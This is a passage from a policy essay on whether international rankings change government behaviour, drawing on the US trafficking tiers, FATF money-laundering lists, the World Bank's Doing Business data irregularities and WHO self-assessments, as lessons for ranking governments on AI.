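A good grade does not always mean that enforcement is improving. Guyana kept its Tier 1 grade in 2026 even though its trafficking investigations fell from 31 to 16 and it referred only 25 of 390 victims to care (The Rio Times, *Guyana Trafficking Probes Halve as US Keeps Tier 1*, 2026). Cabo Verde rose from the watch list to Tier 2 after one new prosecution and no convictions (The Rio Times, *Cabo Verde Moves Up to Tier 2 on Trafficking*, 2026). Both countries are small, so a few cases can change the figures a great deal.

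The trafficking evidence suggests that more governments will set up a national AI safety institute or pass an AI law if a ranking gives them credit for it. The evidence gives much less reason to expect that companies in those countries will build safer models.

Some of the enforcement that followed bad grades also harmed people it was supposed to protect. The State Department put Japan on the watch list in 2004, and one of its concerns was that traffickers were using Japanese visas for foreign entertainers. Japan criminalised trafficking in 2005 and tightened the visa rules. The number of Filipino entertainers entering the country then fell from more than 80,000 in 2004 to fewer than 9,000 in 2006. The sociologist Rhacel Parreñas worked in a Tokyo hostess club for her book *Illicit Flirtations* (2011). She concluded that these women were generally not trafficking victims, and that the new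 rules deprived many of them of their livelihoods and made others more dependent on middlemen.

Cambodia passed a broad anti-trafficking law in 2008, after several years of American pressure. Police then rounded up sex workers, and *Off the Streets* (Human Rights Watch, 2010) documented beatings, extortion and arbitrary detention. The Cambodian police were responsible for these abuses, and the law might have passed without the American grades. But critics of the TIP Report have long argued that it puts too much weight on prosecutions and convictions. The Congressional Research Service cites advocates who warn that this emphasis can do harm in countries where the justice system works badly.

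### How diplomacy affected the grades

The State Department has to grade foreign governments and also keep good relations with many of them. Its trafficking office proposes the grades, but the bureaus that manage relations with each region can object. In 2006 the office and the bureaus disagreed about 46 per cent of the countries they graded. By 2011 the share had fallen to 22 per cent.

The best-known disputes came in 2015. In August, Reuters reported that the office had disagreed with other parts of the department over the grades of 17 countries and had won only three times, its worst record in 15 years. China, Cuba, India, Malaysia, Mexico and Uzbekistan were among the countries that received better grades than the office had recommended.

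Malaysia fell to Tier 3 in 2014, after four years on the watch list. In 2015 the United States was negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that included Malaysia, and Congress had just barred fast-track approval for trade agreements with Tier 3 countries. The State Department then moved Malaysia back up to the watch list, citing changes in Malaysian law. Only two months earlier, Malaysian police had found mass graves at suspected trafficking camps near the Thai border. Many members of Congress and campaign groups concluded that the trade negotiations were the reason for the upgrade. Tier 3 posed little threat to Malaysia's aid, since the country had received a full waiver each time it was there.

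Cuba also moved from Tier 3 to the watch list that year, within days of restoring diplomatic relations with the United States. No published document proves that diplomacy decided either grade, but both upgrades went against the recommendations of the office that knew most about trafficking, and both suited American policy at the time. Any government that graded others on AI while negotiating with them over chips or trade would also be tempted to let those negotiations influence its grades.

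The State Department also made its decisions hard to check. *Human Trafficking* (GAO, 2016), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the 2015 and 2016 reports did not clearly explain some grades or changes of grade. The review also noted that officials considered the trafficking report useful but that the department had not systematically assessed whether it worked.

Congress responded with two laws, which President Trump signed on 8 and 9 January 2019. They changed the rules now found in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* in four ways:

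- The president can delay an automatic downgrade for only one year instead of two, so a country can spend at most three years in a row on the watch list.
- A country that falls to Tier 3 after more than two years on the watch list, and later returns to the list, can stay there for only one year.
- The department must base Tier 1 and Tier 2 grades on what a government has actually done, and cannot count promises about the following year.
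- The department must explain every change of grade and link it to the minimum standards.

In June 2019 the department moved Cuba and Saudi Arabia to Tier 3 after four years on the watch list, and The Gambia after two. Seven other countries received waivers. The downgrades may show that the new limits worked, but relations with Cuba had deteriorated by then, so downgrading it no longer conflicted with American policy. Cuba was still in Tier 3 in 2026 (Nunez, 2026, *U.S. Human Trafficking Report Highlights Cuban Recruitment for Mercenary Roles in Ukraine*).

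State Department officials still have a good deal of freedom in ranking countries. They decide what counts as a "significant" effort, and when a country runs out of time on the watch list, they can move it up to Tier 2 instead of down to Tier 3. They can also still give some credit for promises. The department's questionnaire for the 2026 report, which Cambodia's counter-trafficking committee (NCCT) posted online, allows officials to consider a written national plan when choosing between the watch list and Tier 3.

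These rules also can't stop an administration from being too hard on a government it dislikes. In 2025 the department put Brazil and South Africa on the watch list while both governments had tense relations with the Trump administration (Reuters, *US puts Brazil, South Africa on human trafficking watch list*, 2025). The department said that neither country had demonstrated progress, which may be true, and South Africa had been on the list before, in 2019. But after the disputes of 2015, outsiders can hardly tell whether such a grade reflects trafficking policy or an unrelated quarrel.

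### The report in 2025 and 2026

The United States has continued to grade other countries while cutting its own work against trafficking. The 2025 report appeared about three months late, after deep staff cuts at the trafficking office, and the secretary of state did not hold the usual public launch, according to PACT's *Inside the 2025 TIP Report* (2025). The missing launch was a bigger change than the delay, because the department had never met its original deadline of 1 June, but secretaries of state had presided over every launch up to 2019. The grades are meant to work through reputation, so they depend on publicity.

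The cuts also made the American grade harder to defend. The United States has graded itself since 2010 and was still in Tier 1 in 2025. ATEST (2025), a coalition of anti-trafficking groups, pointed out that the government was reducing staff and funding and had let parts of its main anti-trafficking law lapse. It said that whether the country would be in Tier 1 the following year was an "open question". ATEST (2026) later asked the department to consider the cuts to overseas programmes when grading the United States.

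GAO's *Human Trafficking* (2025) reported that a pause in foreign aid and a reorganisation of the State Department had ended anti-trafficking projects abroad. The department planned to concentrate on producing the trafficking report. It released the 2026 edition on 8 October, more than three months after the current deadline of 30 June, with a short statement, the U.S. Department of State's *Release of the 2026 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2026). The leaked cables suggest that advice and pressure from American diplomats produced much of the report's effect in earlier years. If so, the grades will probably achieve less with fewer staff and projects to support them.

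## Did the money-laundering lists change what governments did?

Unlike the US State Department, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) cannot withhold aid or vote on loans. Governments still take its lists seriously, mainly because they expect banks and investors to avoid listed countries, though researchers disagree about how much money those countries lose. After being listed or threatened with listing, many governments have passed the laws FATF wanted, but in many places those laws have changed little in practice.

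### How a country gets onto the grey list

FATF has about 40 members, and regional sister bodies extend its 40 recommendations to more than 200 jurisdictions. Under these recommendations, countries should, for example, criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, require banks to check who their customers are, and be able to find out who really owns a company.

Listing starts with a mutual evaluation, a peer review that each country goes through about once a decade. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) describe the process in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper. FATF's secretariat sets the dates at least six months before the visit. It usually sends five experts from other countries, including specialists in law, finance and policing, for about ten working days.

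The inspectors give two sets of grades. For technical compliance, they check whether the country has the laws and institutions that each of the 40 recommendations requires. For effectiveness, they judge how well the system works on 11 points, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. At least 27 weeks then pass before FATF's members discuss the report at a plenary meeting. In that time, outside reviewers comment on the draft, and the government reads it and argues with the inspectors about the grades. The plenary has the final say, and FATF then publishes the report.

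In the round of evaluations now ending, 20 or more failing grades on the 40 recommendations were one of several triggers for closer review. A country under review normally had a year to fix its main weaknesses before FATF could list it. If it did not fix enough, FATF agreed an action plan with the government, with a deadline for each item, and added the country to the grey list. The government has to commit to the plan at a high political level, so a grey listing is partly a public promise to reform.

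FATF updates its lists every February, June and October. Once a country has completed its plan, inspectors visit again to check that the reforms are real, and the plenary then removes it from the list. Among countries listed between 2010 and 2020, the median stay was three and a half years. The black list is for countries with serious weaknesses that have made too little progress or do not cooperate. FATF asks its members to require their banks to apply extra checks to business with these countries or, in the worst cases, to restrict that business.

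### The lists in late 2026

The black list has three countries. FATF asks for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and for extra checks on Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). On 30 October 2026 it took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list and added none. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), published in June, listed 22 jurisdictions, so 18 remain: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen.

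Most of these countries are poor or middle-income, and none is a major financial power. FATF has listed some of its own members, keeping Turkey and South Africa on the grey list for more than two years each. But it has never put Russia, whose membership it suspended, on the current lists. Pakistan complained of political motives while it was on the grey list.

Vietnam has fallen behind on its action plan. The deadlines for ten items had passed by May 2025. The Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒 reported in *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查* (2026) that FATF has said it will consider further steps if it sees no concrete progress by February 2027. Myanmar could face countermeasures if it misses the same deadline.

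A new round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years. It puts more weight on effectiveness, which a government cannot improve just by passing a law. Countries also receive a list of key actions to complete within three years. FATF (2026) adopted the reports on Canada and Turkey under the new rules in June. None of the three-year deadlines has passed, so it is too early to know whether the change will improve enforcement.

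FATF is also reviewing countries with large cryptocurrency industries and plans to publish the first results in June 2027. According to 品傳媒, FATF has not named these countries or explained exactly how it will choose them.

### Governments passed the laws

FATF used no lists for its first 11 years. It relied on peer pressure among its members, and its archives show that they explicitly rejected the idea of a blacklist. But small countries with large financial sectors had good reason to refuse the rules, because they attracted business partly by offering secrecy. In 2000 FATF therefore reviewed 29 non-member jurisdictions and put 15 of them on a list of "non-cooperative" countries and territories. Its members prepared penalties that ranged from warning banks to imposing full economic sanctions.

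Governments responded quickly to FATF's first blacklist. Nershi (2021), in *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*, reports that the four largest offshore centres on the list, the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama, quickly met all of FATF's demands. Seven other countries made large concessions, and three did enough to avoid sanctions. Only Nauru moved too slowly to avoid them. Nershi argues that the blacklist worked through coercion by FATF's powerful members more than through shame or investors' reactions.

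FATF later dropped that blacklist, and in 2010 it began using a version of the current system, which rarely involves sanctions. The best evidence on its effects is political scientist Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). She found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. In her account, banks moved money away from listed countries, which made it expensive for governments to delay.

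Some of the timing fits her account. The Philippines passed a law against terrorist financing in June 2012, the month FATF was due to decide whether to downgrade the country. In both the Philippines and Thailand, officials and business groups pushed for reform because they feared the lists. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) describes how businesses and civil society groups warned their governments of economic damage, and how governments gave the same warning to opponents of the new laws.

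Governments also faced pressure from outside the lists. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council required every state to criminalise terrorist financing, and the United States pressed for such laws directly. Still, Morse's result resembles what Kelley and Simmons found for trafficking laws. Nershi reports that by 2021, 96 per cent of states fully or largely met FATF's requirement to make money laundering a crime.

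### Does listing cost a country money?

Morse's account depends on banks reducing their business with listed countries. She tested this with quarterly figures for 2010 to 2015 on cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of how much business international banks do with a country. Her model compared each country with itself over time and controlled for factors including growth, inflation and public debt. Listing was associated with a fall of about 14 per cent in these liabilities (a coefficient of -0.157 on a logarithmic scale).

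Devin Case-Ruchala and Mark Nance reran this analysis in 2024 and found that the result depended on a small part of the data. Many countries had not published figures for all the control variables, and the model dropped every quarter in which one was missing. This cut the data from 3,288 observations to 656, leaving only ten of the 47 listed countries and 39 that were never listed. They also found an effect of 14 per cent suspiciously large, because the median fall in these liabilities during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 was only about 10 per cent.

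They first removed the control variables but kept the same 656 observations. The estimate barely moved, to -0.148, so they could leave the controls out and add back the missing countries. With 2,680 observations, the coefficient shrank to -0.029 and was no longer statistically significant. When they instead filled the gaps in the controls with estimated values, the coefficient became slightly positive.

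Models like Morse's can give misleading results when countries join a list at different times, because they partly compare newly listed countries with countries already on the list. Case-Ruchala and Nance also tried a newer method that compares each group of newly listed countries with countries that were never listed. Applying it to data up to 2020, they found no significant effect on bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

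However, the lack of a significant effect doesn't show that there was none. For quarterly bank liabilities, the newer method gave a 95 per cent range from a fall of about 35 per cent to a rise of about 26 per cent (-0.43 to 0.23 on a log scale). Morse's 14 per cent is well inside that range. The simpler model, with 2,680 observations, does suggest a much smaller effect, but the two researchers distrust that type of model. Their work is a good reason to doubt Morse's figure, but it doesn't rule out moderate harm.

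Other researchers have found such harm. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and chose their control variables using lasso, a statistical procedure that selects the best predictors of the outcome from a long list. This gives researchers less freedom to pick controls that favour a particular result.

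Lagarda and Verastegui built on that approach with more frequent data from 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed. They found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP around a listing. In a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, that would mean about $325 million to $650 million less coming in each quarter. The IMF estimate is three to six times larger as a share of GDP. Outflows changed less, and less consistently.

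Their second test checked whether inflows dropped suddenly when FATF published its list. A country's reputation for weak controls builds up over years, but the listing happens on a known date, so a sharp break at that date is more likely to come from the listing. Inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The main data are quarterly, however, so something else in the same quarter could have contributed to the drop. The estimated drop was somewhat larger when they used the date of an earlier public announcement instead, which suggests that some banks and investors had reacted before the formal listing.

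The table gives the main estimates for the current lists and one from Matthew Collin and colleagues, who used records of payment messages between banks in 2016.

| Study | Data | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Morse | Cross-border bank liabilities, quarterly, ten listed countries | Fall of about 14% |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | The same measure, 47 listed countries | No significant change |
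| Collin and colleagues | Number of payments between banks, monthly | 7–10% fewer payments received, no consistent change in payments sent |
| Kida and Paetzold | Capital inflows, 89 emerging and developing countries | Fall of 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Capital and banking inflows, quarterly, 45 listed countries | Fall of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Bank liabilities are the total outstanding at a given time, while capital inflows are the new money that arrives in a quarter. A modest fall in new money could be hard to see in the total. Several of the older studies used annual data, which can also hide a short drop, since a country listed in October spends most of that year unlisted.

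The measured harm also depends on which countries a study includes. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, countries that trade a lot, and those that had been more open to foreign capital. An average that includes richer or more closed economies will therefore show less harm. Nershi, however, found that the blacklist of 2000 hardly affected the poorest countries, and that those with large service sectors lost most. She compared each listed country with a weighted mix of similar unlisted ones and found lower GDP per head over the following decade in a third of her sample. The OECD was running a campaign against tax havens at the same time and named many of the same places, so that campaign may have caused some of the loss.

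The researchers also disagree about how banks behave. Case-Ruchala and Nance interviewed people who worked in or with the industry and found that FATF's lists were a small part of what banks looked at. One compliance officer quoted in earlier research had 35 pages of list titles alone. Many banks buy detailed profiles of individual customers from specialist companies, so a warning about a whole country adds little to what they know. A group of 13 global banks publishes a 107-question questionnaire for checking other banks, and none of the questions is about the FATF lists.

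Lagarda and Verastegui argue instead that many banks use automated systems that sort countries by risk and change a country's category when FATF publishes its list. The systems then apply extra checks or lower limits to every payment. Public authorities encourage banks to respond to the list. Newsroom America reported that after the October update, the US Treasury's financial crime office told American institutions to consider FATF's position when reviewing their procedures. Case-Ruchala and Nance relied on a handful of interviews, almost all with people at Western institutions, so they may have missed how smaller banks or automated systems treat a listed country. But Lagarda and Verastegui inferred their explanation from changes in financial flows and did not observe banks' decisions directly.

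A listing probably reduces the money flowing into many emerging economies, modestly on average and by much more in a few cases. The 14 per cent figure should not serve as a general estimate. Some of the loss seems to outlast the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned after a country came off the list, probably because a foreign bank that has closed its accounts there has to pay to set them up again.

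Governments may have acted mainly on what they expected to lose from being listed. One official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect of blacklisting was like "a gun to the head". Case-Ruchala and Nance call the fear of listing a "rational myth", meaning a belief that people accept because the system looks technical and well designed, without checking whether it works as they assume. They did not retest Morse's finding about laws, so it could be right even if her explanation for it is wrong.

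FATF could rely on a widespread belief that banks would punish a listed country. That belief rested on real sanctions in 2000 and on rules that already required banks to screen their customers. Anyone copying the lists for AI would have to persuade governments to fear a penalty that nobody had yet seen.

### Better laws, weaker results

FATF's own assessments show a wide gap between laws and practice. Its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) put technical compliance at 76 per cent, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but found effectiveness far lower. About 52 per cent of the countries assessed had the laws needed to find out who really owns a company, but only 9 per cent met FATF's requirements for making such measures effective.

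Some of that gap is delay, since police and courts need time to learn how to use a new law. But it also reflects how FATF evaluated countries. Until 2013 it concentrated on whether a country had the right laws and institutions, so a government could earn a much better report without convicting anybody. Nkechikwu Valerie Azinge-Egbiri, a legal scholar, has described African governments that presented themselves as compliant while doing little about illicit money. Lagarda and Verastegui cite later work by her and her colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance that still carry economic costs. These are cases of paper compliance, in which a government adopts the measures a ranker counts but changes little in practice.

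FATF has listed Panama three times. Panama was on the 2000 blacklist and met FATF's demands within about a year. FATF put it on the grey list in 2014 and removed it in February 2016, after it passed new laws. Less than two months later, journalists published the Panama Papers, a huge leak from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca. Nershi notes that the leak revealed banks and law firms around the world routinely breaking anti-money-laundering rules. In June 2019 FATF put Panama back on the grey list, partly because it still could not reliably identify who owned its companies. It stayed there until October 2023, according to White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*.

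Panama's return to the list in 2019 shows that a country could complete an agreed plan and leave the list while a central weakness remained. The leaked documents do not prove that FATF was wrong to remove Panama in 2016, since most of them came from earlier years. FATF had also begun to grade effectiveness by 2019, so Panama faced a harder test that year.

The most direct evidence on practice comes from an experiment by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, published as *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as customers, they sent more than 7,000 emails, across over 180 countries, to firms that set up companies for clients. FATF's rules call for such firms to identify their clients. Some emails gave reasons for suspicion, such as a sender from a country associated with corruption or terrorism. The researchers recorded whether each firm asked for proper identification.

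Nearly half of the firms that replied did not follow FATF's rules. Firms in tax havens complied more often than firms in rich OECD countries, although FATF had put several of the havens on its first blacklist and had never listed the United States or the United Kingdom. Nershi reports that compliance rates in the experiment were 30 per cent for the United States and 52 per cent for the United Kingdom. Mentioning FATF and its rules by name in some of the emails made no significant difference to how firms behaved.

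These results measure firms' first replies, and some firms might have asked for documents later. American law also did not generally require such firms to identify the owners of the companies they created, so many of the American firms broke an international standard but not American law. But by not requiring this, the American government failed to do what FATF asked. FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for company ownership in 2016 and still did not list it.

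More favourably for FATF, firms in the havens, which had been under heavy pressure since 2000, were among the more careful when the researchers wrote to them. Pressure may therefore have changed practice as well as laws where FATF applied it hardest. The study cannot show this, because nobody ran the same test before 2000 and the havens had other reasons to tighten their controls, including pressure over tax.

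Nershi later tried to measure enforcement without relying on inspectors. Criminals who want to avoid a check often keep each payment just below the amount that triggers it, so she searched records from cryptocurrency exchanges for unusual clusters of trades at particular sizes. Countries varied in how strictly they enforced a new rule for these exchanges, and she concluded that existing evaluations, including international ones, do not measure enforcement well.

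None of these studies shows whether the lists reduced money laundering itself. Lagarda and Verastegui say this explicitly about their own results, which concern financial flows, not crime. Launderers hide what they do, so no reliable count of laundering exists from before or after the lists. Higher costs at banks could even push some payments into informal transfer networks or cryptocurrency, where the authorities see less.

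### Who bore the costs

The harm fell partly on people who had nothing to do with laundering. To send and receive dollars or euros, a bank in a small country usually needs an account at a larger foreign bank, called a correspondent. If the correspondent decides that the country is too much trouble, it can close the account, and importers, migrant workers' families and aid groups lose a way to send or receive money. Banks call this "de-risking". It has many causes besides FATF's lists, including large American fines and the low profits on small accounts, but research reviewed by Lagarda and Verastegui found fewer correspondent relationships after grey-listing.

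Aid may fall as well. Louis de Koker and colleagues found in 2023 that grey-listing was associated with lower development assistance and less lending from international institutions. Case-Ruchala and Nance found a similar link for World Bank aid in one of their models, but it disappeared under the newer method. Losing aid would be especially perverse, because countries on the grey list have agreed to reform and many need money and trained staff to do it.

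The standards also caused problems for charities. FATF's recommendation on non-profit organisations used to describe them as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists, which gave banks a reason to avoid them. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, about two thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with banks, such as delayed transfers, extra demands for documents or closed accounts. The United States is not a listed country, so the harm came more from the wider rules and banks' caution than from any grade.

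Some governments also used the rules against their critics. In July 2020 Serbia's anti-money-laundering office asked banks for the records of dozens of civil society groups and individuals, including investigative journalists. UN human rights experts protested that the government was misusing its powers. Serbia had left the grey list in 2019, after strengthening the system it later used to request these records. FATF had encouraged countries to build up such powers, though it had not asked them to use the powers this way. The police abuses in Cambodia similarly followed American pressure over trafficking.

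FATF has changed several of its rules in response. In 2016 it stopped describing charities as particularly vulnerable, and in 2023 it told governments to apply proportionate measures only to charities at real risk. In June 2026 it rewrote its recommendation on terrorist sanctions so that the sanctions do not block money and goods for humanitarian aid and basic needs. It has also revised its advice to banks to make it easier for poor people to open accounts.

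FATF changed how it decides whether to list poor countries. In the new round, it gives priority to its own members, other high-income countries and those with financial sectors worth more than $10 billion. It will normally not consider the least developed countries for listing unless they pose a significant risk, and it gives them up to two years instead of one to improve before it decides. Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen were still on the grey list in late 2026, and the new rules do not restore business that a country may already have lost.

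## How do governments and rankers game the grades?

Governments gamed FATF's grades when they passed the laws it called for but didn't enforce them, because this raised their grades without improving what the grades were supposed to measure. Rankers can also game grades, by changing a country's marks to please or punish its government. Both problems affected Doing Business, the World Bank's ranking of countries by how easy they make it to run a firm. The Bank published the first report in 2003 and closed the project in 2021, after investigators found that Bank officials had changed the data for several countries.

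### Did the ranking speed up reforms?

Doing Business measured how much time and money a firm needed for tasks such as registering, getting a construction permit or enforcing a contract. A country could improve its rank by cutting either. The World Bank put its first data online in the early 2000s but did not rank every country until 2006. It ranked them to create pressure. "Once you start keeping score everyone wants to win", its staff wrote in 2005.

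Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, tested whether publishing the ranks sped up reform. They looked at four measures of how hard it was to start a business in 134 countries: the number of procedures, the number of days, the cost, and the minimum capital the owner had to pay in. They compared each country's figures before and after 2006, holding constant the previous year's figure, the size and growth of the economy, the type of government and loans from the World Bank.

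All four measures were lower after 2006 than the model would otherwise predict. But they had already been falling, and when the researchers allowed for a steady trend, only two results held up, with costs about 5 per cent lower than expected and the number of procedures about 2 per cent lower. Both results are significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 per cent.

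Doshi and colleagues call these effects modest and point out that the test was hard, since the Bank had already published data for several years, and lists of the best and worst countries in 2005, before it ranked every country. But every country entered the ranking in the same year, so there was no unranked group for comparison, and other worldwide changes around 2006 could have contributed to the effects. The evidence that ranking caused reform is therefore weaker here than in the trafficking study.

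The committees that governments set up are better evidence that they cared about their ranks. By 2015 more than 50 countries had committees that used the Doing Business indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014 these countries averaged 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 in other countries. They also gained about one place per reform, compared with about half a place elsewhere, so they seem to have picked reforms that counted for more in the ranking. However, the researchers did not know when each committee began, and governments already keen on reform may have been more likely to set one up.

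Many officials said that a better rank would attract investors. Doshi and colleagues tested this belief on 150 American investment professionals, who read four economic facts about an unnamed emerging economy. Some were also told that it ranked 30th, others that it ranked 130th, and the rest saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, people who saw the higher rank were 1.1 points more willing to recommend investing than people who saw the lower one. The difference between people who saw the higher rank and people who saw no rank was not statistically significant. A bad rank therefore deterred investors more than a good rank attracted them. The choice was hypothetical and based on very few facts, so the effect on real investment could be much smaller.

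India openly organised its reforms around the indicators. Narendra Modi became prime minister in 2014 and promised to raise the country from about 130th place to 50th, and later to 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, the industry department published 46 proposals that matched the Bank's indicators almost exactly. The government cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one. It also agreed a 98-point plan with the states and ranked them on how well they followed it. Seven of the top ten states in one of these rankings had governments led by Modi's party, either because they cooperated more or because the central government favoured its allies. India later climbed 30 places in one year.

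Some of these reforms probably helped Indian firms, since cutting pointless paperwork is useful even when a government does it to gain a better rank. But a better rank did not guarantee that firms would notice any difference. Doshi and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, which found that the formal rules Doing Business measured were largely unrelated to what firms reported in the World Bank's own surveys. Firms in some countries with low ranks for construction permits obtained them faster than firms in countries with higher ranks.

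### How officials changed the grades

In June 2020, World Bank employees reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions of *Doing Business*. The Bank disclosed the problem that August in its *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) and hired the law firm WilmerHale in January 2021 to investigate. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) drew on 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

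China was due to fall from 78th place to 85th in the 2018 edition, published in October 2017. The Bank was then asking its member governments for more capital, and China was an important participant in those talks. Chinese officials had complained for months that their rank did not reflect their reforms. The investigators did not consider these complaints improper, but found that the Bank's leaders responded by pressuring the team that produced the ranking.

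Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, first asked the team to include Hong Kong's data in China's score, which would have lifted China to 70th. According to the investigators, Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected this idea for political reasons and asked for another solution. Team leaders then worked with her adviser Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business, to find data points they could plausibly defend changing. They changed three, on starting a business, legal rights in lending, and taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point, and the published report again ranked China 78th.

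According to Machen and colleagues, Jordan was first on a draft list of the countries that had improved most in the 2020 edition of Doing Business, with Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, who by then supervised the report, told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. An employee went to Jordan and confirmed that its data were correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects that the report graded, and Djankov had publicly predicted that this advice would improve the country's results.

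Azerbaijan's score, by contrast, went down. Djankov suspected its government of influencing the local experts who supplied the data. The team checked the reforms and confirmed most of them, but the investigators found that he still ordered the team to leave out reforms on three topics. He also brought forward a change in method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Leaving out the reforms lowered the score by nearly two points and took Azerbaijan off the list of most improved countries.

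The people accused disputed much of this. Kim said his aides might have mistaken his interest in China's rank for an instruction to improve it, and the investigators found no proof that he had ordered any change. Georgieva, who was head of the International Monetary Fund when the findings came out, said in an IMF (2021) statement that she disagreed "fundamentally" with them as far as they concerned her. Kurtenbach (2021), in *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*, reported that the Fund's board expressed full confidence in her. The board said its own review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role.

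Djankov denied any part in revising the 2018 edition. He attributed the Saudi change to two officials in the Bank's Middle East department, who denied suggesting that Jordan should lose first place. He defended his decision on Azerbaijan but admitted that he may have been wrong to change the method without telling governments first. These disputes are about who was responsible for the data irregularities. The Bank's earlier reviews had concluded that the irregularities occurred.

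The World Bank (2021) ended Doing Business on 16 September 2021, the day it released the investigation. By then, bad data may have spread to other indices. The World Bank's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* lists three well-known ones that used Doing Business figures, including the World Economic Forum's competitiveness index. Paul Romer, a former chief economist of the Bank, had warned that officials could easily manipulate country rankings, and argues in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that these events proved him right.

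### What replaced Doing Business

The Bank's new report, Business Ready or B-READY, has no overall score or rank. According to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the report scores each country separately on its regulations, its public services for firms and how well the two work in practice. It sorts countries into five groups of equal size on each of these. The Bank surveys firms about their experience and consults private experts. Governments can fill in the questionnaires too, but the Bank uses their answers only as a check. It also publishes the detailed data, writes down its procedures and records changes.

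The first edition of B-READY, in 2024, covered 50 economies. The World Bank's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025* (2025) came out on 29 December 2025 and covered 101, according to Asia-Plus' *World Bank assesses global business climate* (2026). The Bank calls this an interim edition, with a fuller one due in 2026. The 2025 edition included Azerbaijan and Jordan but not China, India or Saudi Arabia. The World Bank's *Economies covered by B-READY* lists those three for the 2026 edition, which will be a harder test of the new safeguards.

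The new format reduces the reward for a small change in the data, because one extra point will usually leave a country in the same group. But a country near the edge of a group could still gain a lot from one point, or fall because others improved faster, as China nearly did in 2017. The Bank also publishes the scores, so anyone can turn them back into a ranking. When the first edition appeared, a Reuters report by Lawder, *World Bank launches new business climate survey*, named Hungary, Estonia and Singapore as the winners in the three categories. Governments are also preparing for the new indicators, and Outlook Business' *India May Face Challenges in Achieving Good Scores on Some Parameters* reports that a think tank has already identified where India is likely to score badly.

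### When governments grade themselves

A government can raise its grade even more easily if it grades itself. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must be able to detect and respond to dangerous outbreaks, and every year they report their own readiness to the World Health Organization (WHO). In 2016 the WHO added a second measure, the Joint External Evaluation, in which outside experts visit countries that volunteer and score many of the same abilities, such as laboratory testing and disease surveillance.

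Tsai and Katz's *Measuring Global Health Security* compared self-evaluations with outside evaluations in 32 countries that had both in the same year. The outside scores were consistently 1 to 1.5 points lower, on a scale where 5 is the best mark. Tsai and Turbat's *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations* (2020) found a gap of the same size using 74 outside evaluations.

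Part of that gap may have come from honest disagreement. Tsai and Turbat expected governments to exaggerate less in countries with strong civil liberties, where journalists and voters can check official claims. But once they accounted for a country's level of development, they found no clear link between civil liberties and the size of the gap. More developed countries had about three times the odds of a large gap. The researchers think experts in those countries may have interpreted the questions differently from the visiting evaluators.

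The wording of the questions seems to have mattered. In *Improvement in annual reporting of self-assessments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, WHO officials Kandel, Chungong and Mahjour (2019) compared scores before and after the organisation replaced its questionnaire in 2018. The old version had 256 questions. On the new one, governments chose one of five levels for each of 24 indicators.

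| Year | Average self-assessed score | Average outside score |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, old questionnaire | 75% | 56% |
| 2018, new questionnaire | 53.2% | 52.6% |

The gap almost disappeared, and the two sets of scores agreed more closely country by country, with the correlation rising from 0.59 to 0.87. Countries are very unlikely to have lost so much of their ability to handle outbreaks in a year, so most of the fall must reflect a change in how governments answered. The simpler questions probably left less room for generous answers. But many governments had also been through an outside evaluation by then, and some may have repeated the evaluators' marks.

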